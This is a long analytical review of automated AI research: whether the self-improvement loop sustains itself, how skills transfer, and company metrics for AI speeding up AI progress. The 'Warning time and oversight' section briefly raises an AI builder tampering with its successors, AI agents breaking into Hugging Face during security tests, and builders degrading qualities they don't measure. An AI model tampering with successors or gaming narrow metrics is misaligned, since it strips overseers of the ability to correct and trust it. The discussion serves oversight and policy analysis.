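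| The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories with compute budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars | The leading systems come from such companies | Right so far |
| AI will become more useful along fairly smooth trends | AI could do research tasks lasting seconds in 2023 and hours to days in 2026 | Mostly right on this measure |
| Most progress will come from larger models, better data and training objectives, better architectures and optimizers, and teams of models (50% confidence) | Recent progress fits these categories | Right so far, but the categories are very broad |
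| When AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion | Nobody has shown that the pace has doubled | Too early |
| AI will surpass people at 15–60% of tasks before it does so at AI research | AI has not surpassed people at AI research as a whole | Too early |
| World output will double in four years before it doubles in one | Neither has happened | Too early |

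The third prediction is harder to score than it appears in the table, because a smooth trend can look like a jump to anyone who checks it once a year. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's figure for research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

The correct predictions do little to settle the dispute, because the other side hadn't disputed them. Soares said he didn't hold the view Christiano was criticising, and in 2021 Yudkowsky had readily agreed that more primitive systems would come before anything drastic. Christiano wrote that if the two sides agreed about the next five years, neither should treat those years as evidence for its view.

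The prediction about money is a more useful test, since on the threshold view AI could transform research while earning little elsewhere. But Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep capable systems from having much effect on the economy, so low earnings might reflect slow adoption rather than a lack of ability.

As of late 2026, machines have taken over much of the engineering, which counts against the version of the threshold view in which people do nearly all the research until the last moment. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains are approaching the level at which the loop would sustain itself. A sudden change is still possible, but it would have to come from machines getting better at work they still do badly, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

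## Whether faster machine learning research produces broadly capable systems

The effect of automated AI research on other fields depends on what the resulting systems can do, however quickly the automation happens. A narrow system can build broadly capable ones. For example, the optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun and helped train Kimi K2, a large general model. Inventing Muon required no knowledge of law or medicine. Kimi K2 learned about such subjects from its training text, and a better optimizer let it do so with less computation. A machine that understood only optimizers could make the same kind of contribution.

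General systems can also build narrow ones, for example when coding agents fine-tune a model only for finance. The breadth of a new system depends mostly on its training data and what its developers reward. Automated research may improve some abilities much faster than others, because a builder can most easily improve the abilities it can score.

### Research skill without other skills

Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability (*C*₁), the ability to improve algorithms, from broad capability (*C*₂), the ability to do other economically valuable work. Better algorithms can raise both, but only *C*₁ helps to find the next improvement. Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on *C*₁ but not *C*₂, so research could keep accelerating while systems got little better at anything else.

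Whether *C*₂ accelerates too depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to it. Suppose efficiency doubles twice a year and each doubling makes systems 10% more useful outside research. Their usefulness there then grows by 21% a year. If efficiency starts to double four times a year but each doubling now adds only 4%, that usefulness grows by 17% a year, slightly more slowly than before, even though research is twice as fast.

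This could happen if data ran short outside research, or if machines surpassed people at improving algorithms well before they did so at other work. Cunningham and colleagues find the second plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. They see no sign of a decline so far. Scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by a similar amount each time training compute has grown by the same factor, over many orders of magnitude. But the index combines benchmarks, so it could miss a shortfall in abilities that nobody has been able to measure.

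Separating machine learning research cleanly from everything else is a strong simplification. Results in mathematics and software are also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would probably include those fields. Gains could also spread to other fields suddenly. A research system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples while in use, which would help in almost any field.

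Narrow skills can also stall recursive self-improvement, as in the growth spurts described earlier. If machines can improve only a process that uses half the training computation, making that process 1% more efficient saves about 0.5% of the total at first, but only 0.09% once the process is ten times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect machines to help most where testing takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. A system that never became good at designing architectures might stop building better successors of any kind.

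### The Goodhart Singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed predicts that, for this reason, automated research in an isolated data centre would produce systems that score very well but disappoint outside the laboratory. Reed's argument has four premises.

First, AI systems get good at what they practise. Developers now build many practice environments by hand, and Mechanize, a company that makes them, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single observed failure. Developers would not need to do this if skills spread easily from one task to another. Interconnects argued in 2025 that laboratories treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that looks almost identical to them, so a steep rise in a score may only reflect where they directed their effort.

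The second premise is that companies lack the material for models to practise most jobs, because most writing about a job only describes it from outside. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes well about Dominion but isn't great at playing it, since learning to produce convincing advice is different from learning to win.

Third, learning more from each example won't help where no examples exist. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would do most for Ukraine's war effort, and asks how well models would write code if the internet had never existed. On this view, most tasks still lack examples to learn from.

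The fourth premise is that simulation can't fill the gap. A builder that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is realistic or whether its successor has improved. Some information, such as whether customers will choose a new product over the old one, also doesn't exist until people act. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finding the plan useless within five minutes.

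If all four premises hold, broad ability has to come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and hard to hide. A laboratory could instead set up its own factories and businesses to collect the data, but that would also take years and a lot of money.

Reed warns that the essay makes bombastic claims and that the premise about missing data is partly a guess. The isolated data centre is also an extreme case, because companies already sell their models, and their customers' work can supply some of the missing data while the research becomes more automated. The third premise is strongest for work that leaves hardly any record and weaker for work such as accounting, where records exist but companies haven't shared them.

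### Friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert grants that models have become central to their own development. But he argues that a runaway loop also requires each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, with no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to make progress closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that automated research is too narrow. Agents can lower a model's loss, but people don't always find the lower-loss model more useful. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving a single metric.

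Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is the difficulty of directing many agents at one problem, partly because similar agents tend to find similar solutions. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Managers also have to decide who gets the chips, though Lambert expects that to cause only a minor delay.

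The limit on directing agents would matter less if machines learned to choose varied tasks themselves. The narrowness problem may be harder to solve, because a builder needs some way to detect damage to abilities it isn't trying to improve.

### Making generality the target

One reply to both arguments is that good training methods carry over between fields, as Muon did between models. The skills that research requires may carry over too. A system that can complete a months-long research project has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, and managing a building site requires the same skills. If the research system also learned very quickly, it could learn what it didn't know about construction while managing the site.

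Reed objects that a builder can't tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But a laboratory could target generality directly by withholding some subjects from the builder and scoring each new method by how quickly a model trained with it learns them. Tuning a model to a few familiar benchmarks would no longer be enough. This would still reward success only at things somebody can test. The only sure way to find out whether a model can run a restaurant would be to let it run one, and it might do so badly even after quickly learning forty withheld subjects.

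### Does practice in mathematics and code help elsewhere?

Experiments on transfer test the premise that systems get good only at what they practise. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains to other fields. To find out why, they trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, one by imitating a stronger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct answer.

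| Average of four benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, including science, code and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

About two thirds of the reinforcement learning gain in the second row comes from a single planning benchmark, on which the original model scored only 10.7%. But the coding score also rose, from 29.7% to 40.6%, whereas imitation lowered it to 21.9%. The harm may come from copying another model rather than from imitation in general. In *ROSS* (2026), a model that retrained on its own mathematics solutions improved on every measured test of code and instruction following. Retraining on code left its mathematics scores roughly unchanged.

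In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained on 5,000 prompts. One copy solved competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another replied to chat prompts, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scored its replies.

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
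| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Mathematics practice raised the coding score by 24 points, though the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but less than half as much as chat practice did. More surprisingly, chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. This partly answers Reed, since developers can turn a quality with no correct answer into a score by training a model to predict what people prefer. A system can still exploit such a score. Language models also judged the conversation tests, so some of the gain may reflect the kinds of answers those models rate highly.

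Training a model in one field helps it more in some other fields than in others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science gained from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables mostly needed training of their own. The suggested reason is that the original models had been trained on much more text about the first group. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained in one field were tested in a different one, and they outperformed the original model in nine of 12 such pairings. The benefits of training in mathematics spread most widely, and writing database queries was the most isolated skill.

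The way a model practises also affects how broadly it improves. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes mathematics training that raised scores on two unrelated benchmarks by about two points. Versions that practised with fixed retrieval of reference material did worse than the original model at finding information.

The experiment closest to a research system's work is in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), which trained Kimi K2.7 Code as a coding agent on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the agent broke something that had worked before. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On one that asks for complete software systems, with time limits of up to ten hours, it finished five of 20 tasks, up from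 one before training, although no training task was that long.

Many of the original model's failures were near misses. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work, for example by keeping track of every requirement, rather than new facts about programming. The same group had earlier trained a model on office work that involved no programming, and its score on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. These are good signs that working habits carry over from one kind of work to another. However, the researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies training data, and a program could check the results in every case.

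Practice in scored fields therefore improves performance in other fields more than Reed's first premise implies. It seems to help most with subjects the model has already read about, and less with open-ended conversation. None of these experiments tested work such as negotiation, where Reed's argument is strongest.

### Fields with slow or costly feedback

Feedback in biology is slow because testing an idea often requires a laboratory experiment. If each experiment takes a month, a team can complete 12 a year one after another, compared with about 105,000 five-minute training runs. Better learning methods could extract more information from each experiment and help choose the next one, but cells would still grow far more slowly than software runs.

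According to Interconnects, a robotics model needs further training just to maintain its performance, because different machines require different kinds of action and conditions in the real world keep changing. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to produce very uneven results, such as solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

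### Warning time and oversight

If abilities spread slowly from the first few fields to the rest, society gets some warning and, as Chan and colleagues point out, more time to respond. If they spread quickly, a laboratory could go from having a better research system to having one that outperforms people in most fields within a few rounds of training, perhaps before outsiders knew about the first system.

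A slow spread of abilities across fields doesn't guarantee safety, because the order in which they arrive also matters, and hacking is one of the fields where machines can improve early. Defences against hacking are also software, so they may improve at a similar speed. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

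Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated research inside companies. That would follow if all dangerous abilities required data from the wider economy. Hacking doesn't seem to require such data, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own security tests.

A builder can also weaken human oversight, even if it has no skill outside research. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A builder whose goals differ from its developers' could tamper with its successors. Even without such goals, a builder can do harm by damaging qualities it doesn't measure. When Huan and colleagues trained a model to imitate mathematics solutions, its average mathematics score rose by 22 points, but its score on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up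 information, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A builder that measured only mathematics would have kept the change, although part of the HaluEval drop may come from answers in the wrong format.

### Research by people and machines together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, propose that laboratories stop trying to remove people from AI research and instead aim for people and AI systems to do it together. Developers would create benchmarks for how well an AI system collaborates with human researchers, then train systems to do better on them, much as they did with coding. The skills would include choosing problems, designing experiments, analysing errors and developing safety methods.

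Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and machines to be both faster and safer than full automation, because the two are currently good at different things. People could also steer the work at each step. The proposal addresses the weaknesses of a narrow builder, since people would make the judgements that no score covers.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to support their claim about speed, and that claim gets weaker as machines improve. Once a machine can do a step almost as well as a person and much faster, the laboratory loses more by waiting for the person than it gains. Weston and Foerster expect successful joint research to end in a system that can improve itself. A company under pressure from competitors would need a reason other than speed to keep people involved until then.

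### Reporting

Outsiders have little way of knowing how much research a company has automated, because companies use their newest research systems internally first. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either cover this use poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. They want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors.

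The reports could cover the share of research contributions made by machines, the pace of algorithmic progress, and how companies divide spending among staff, experiments and running research systems. They could also describe how a company decides to use a research system more widely, who oversees it, and any incidents. Governments could go further and require that outside evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside some companies, as American regulators do with inspectors at nuclear plants. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about giving governments powers to slow research, because a government could misuse them to hold back every company except one it favours.

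Figures on research speed alone would not show whether other abilities are keeping up. Companies would also have to test each new system on work very different from anything in its training, and report how its gains on that work compare with its gains in research.

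## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Companies use four measures to describe how much AI contributes to AI research. The first is the share of code that AI writes. The second is output per engineer, such as lines of code or finished tasks. The third is the share of research led by AI, meaning work that AI carries out while people only supervise. The fourth is the rate of AI progress, meaning how fast new models improve, and it is the only measure that shows whether research as a whole has sped up.

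The other three can rise a lot without it. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 research projects a year. Its engineers each work 40 hours a week, spending 10 writing code and 30 choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. A new coding agent cuts their coding time to two hours. The engineers could now finish 125 projects a year, but the laboratory only has enough chips to run the experiments for 105. They use the spare time to have the agent write charts, tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered with before.

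| Measure | Before the agent | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that machines write | 0% | 90% |
| Lines of code per engineer each week | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of projects led by a machine | 0% | 0% |
| Projects finished in a year | 100 | 105 |

More chips would help only up to a point. Even an agent that wrote all the code instantly would raise the total to just 133 projects, because the other 30 hours of work would remain.

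### Code and output per engineer

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. This figure may understate Claude's share, since some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people. In October, Infobae reported that Anthropic had put the September share at over 90% in a securities filing.

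Output per engineer has grown even faster. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of over 45 times for the third quarter. If the two counts are comparable, output rose more than fivefold in about three months, and it is hard to believe that useful work rose as much. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

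A discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, shows why. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every line requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole week. An eightfold increase therefore means that engineers now do much less other work per line, or that machines have sped up that work too. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

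Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company would probably never have spent that long on it, so the gain is less than four years of work. People also have to review the extra code, which has created a new bottleneck.

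In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model that spring, compared with having no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite an influential study of early-2025 tools, which found that AI had made programmers less productive. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

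### Research led by machines

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is the August figure mentioned earlier, and it counts work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which could overstate Claude's role or miss work that people did away from their computers.

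Even if the ratings are right, Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't directly measure its contribution to progress. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed body of work and people moved to the rest, the same staff could finish all of it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led easy projects, if supervision took much time, or if the company ran short of chips. It could be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%.

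Anthropic tests one part of AI research separately by giving each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asking for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs won't get 52 times faster. But comparing the models' results shows how quickly AI has improved at this type of task.

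Anthropic tested the research judgement of various models on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. Each model saw the session up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But these were all moments when the researcher could have done better. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at spotting a wrong turn, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

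OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

The machine share of research labour depends on how much an hour of an agent's work is worth compared with an hour of a researcher's, which OpenAI doesn't estimate. If they were worth the same, the 3.1 would mean that machines supply 76% of research labour, slightly more than the 72% that the loop needs when *r* is 1.39. If an agent's hour is worth a tenth as much, the share is only 24%. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little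 of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do.

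Its experience in August suggests that computing power is scarce. After new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the computation those models used for reinforcement learning experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other experiments, which offset about 85% of the drop.

The systems behind all these figures are mainly general models that people use for research, such as Claude and the models that run in Codex. Specialized models such as Frontis-MA1 don't appear in the companies' accounts. The figures are therefore evidence about general models put to a narrow use, not about models whose abilities are narrow.

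### The rate of AI progress

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

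Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

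AI research can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, when AI wrote very little of the laboratories' code. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. METR tried to separate the causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

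This makes AI's contribution smaller than the headline figure. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, in which case AI's speedup would be about 1.2 or 2.1.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it received no compensation from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models.

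Anthropic's own estimate in August was slightly more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

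By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

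Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply part of the increase. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to models that Google DeepMind released after the October report. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but a steady trend alone can't show how fast the company would have moved without AI.

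### From faster researchers to faster progress

People disagree about how much a laboratory's overall progress speeds up when its researchers work faster. Anthropic has estimated that AI assistance would have to increase about tenfold from the observed level to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, and finds that very hard to believe. It guesses that working five times as fast would be enough, and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight times.

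The table shows what each view implies if researchers really work four times as fast. It assumes that multiplying their speed by a given factor always multiplies progress by the same amount.

| Who made the estimate | Researcher speed needed to double progress | Progress when researchers work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
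| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

A fourfold gain for individuals therefore becomes a gain of 30% to 80% for the laboratory. METR's figures for October imply about 70%. That doesn't show that Redwood Research is right, because Anthropic had newer models by then and nobody knows how much they sped up its researchers.

### The distance to self-sustaining acceleration

Doubling the pace of research does not necessarily make the loop self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by about 15%, but the observed gain is roughly 9%.

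The 15% threshold comes from two rough estimates. One is that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1. The other is that, across past models, a threefold increase in effective computation is associated with about seven more points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, the seven points from a year of better algorithms would have to triple research effort without that year's hiring and chip purchases. The exact formula for the threshold is 1/(6.5 × *r*), where 6.5 is the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of computation.

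The 9% per point comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This assumes that AI didn't yet help engineers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, since estimates from that time didn't clearly show any benefit.

This calculation has weaknesses beyond the poll's likely exaggeration and its focus on engineering, which is only part of research. The engineers were describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The result also depends heavily on the poll, since the gain would be only 4% per point if the engineers' productivity had doubled.

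Other errors could mean the loop is closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. That would make *r* about 2. The next table shows how much the answer depends on *r*.

| Returns to research effort, *r* | Gain in research productivity needed per point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
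|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | 9.4 times |
| 1.4 | 11% | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 | 8% | 3.4 times |

With *r* at 1.9, the central estimate for language models, the reported fourfold gain would already be enough if it applied to all research. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year because companies run so many more agents, and that would lower *r* unless efficiency is also growing faster.

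The recent gain could also be well above the average. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold even when *r* is 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for continual measurement. Their comparison makes it likely that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the period as a whole, but doesn't rule out that it has come close since.

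### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, provides a longer record. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the horizon was doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. These three models alone don't show an acceleration, since the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

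If the horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in early 2026, it would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, around the end of 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach 500 hours in spring 2029. Chan and colleagues cite extrapolations that fall between these dates, with months-long research projects automated by mid-2028.

Any such date assumes that computing power and research effort will keep growing roughly as they have, and that long tasks are difficult in the same way as short ones. METR tests models on tasks with clear criteria for success, whereas a three-month project usually requires someone to decide along the way what would count as success. The trials of whole research projects described earlier suggest that machines are much weaker at this. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. It could say only that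 Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

A 50% success rate is also low for work that nobody checks. A model that completes each task half the time will finish a project of three consecutive tasks one time in eight. At 80% reliability, it would finish the project about half the time. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80%, so a laboratory that needs higher reliability may mostly just have to wait longer.

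### Forecasts for 2028

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant a system that "could autonomously build its own successor". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but under human supervision.

Anthropic argues that machines may not need much research judgement to get close to recursive self-improvement. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does much of that work well. If people only set directions, each person can oversee far more research than before. Anthropic considers this the most likely future, and says full recursive self-improvement may or may not follow. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would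 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The argument is good evidence that progress will continue to speed up for a while. It is weaker evidence for Clark's forecast, because a system that builds its own successor has to choose research directions as well as follow them. Clark has an unusually good view of the work at one leading company, but also an interest in that company's success.

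Forecasters outside the companies were more cautious a year earlier. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups answered before most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so they might well give higher estimates now.

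These forecasts are about different events. A system could build its successor unaided without making progress three times as fast, for example if it cost as much as the researchers it replaced or had to wait for the same experiments. The pace of progress could also triple while people still chose every project.
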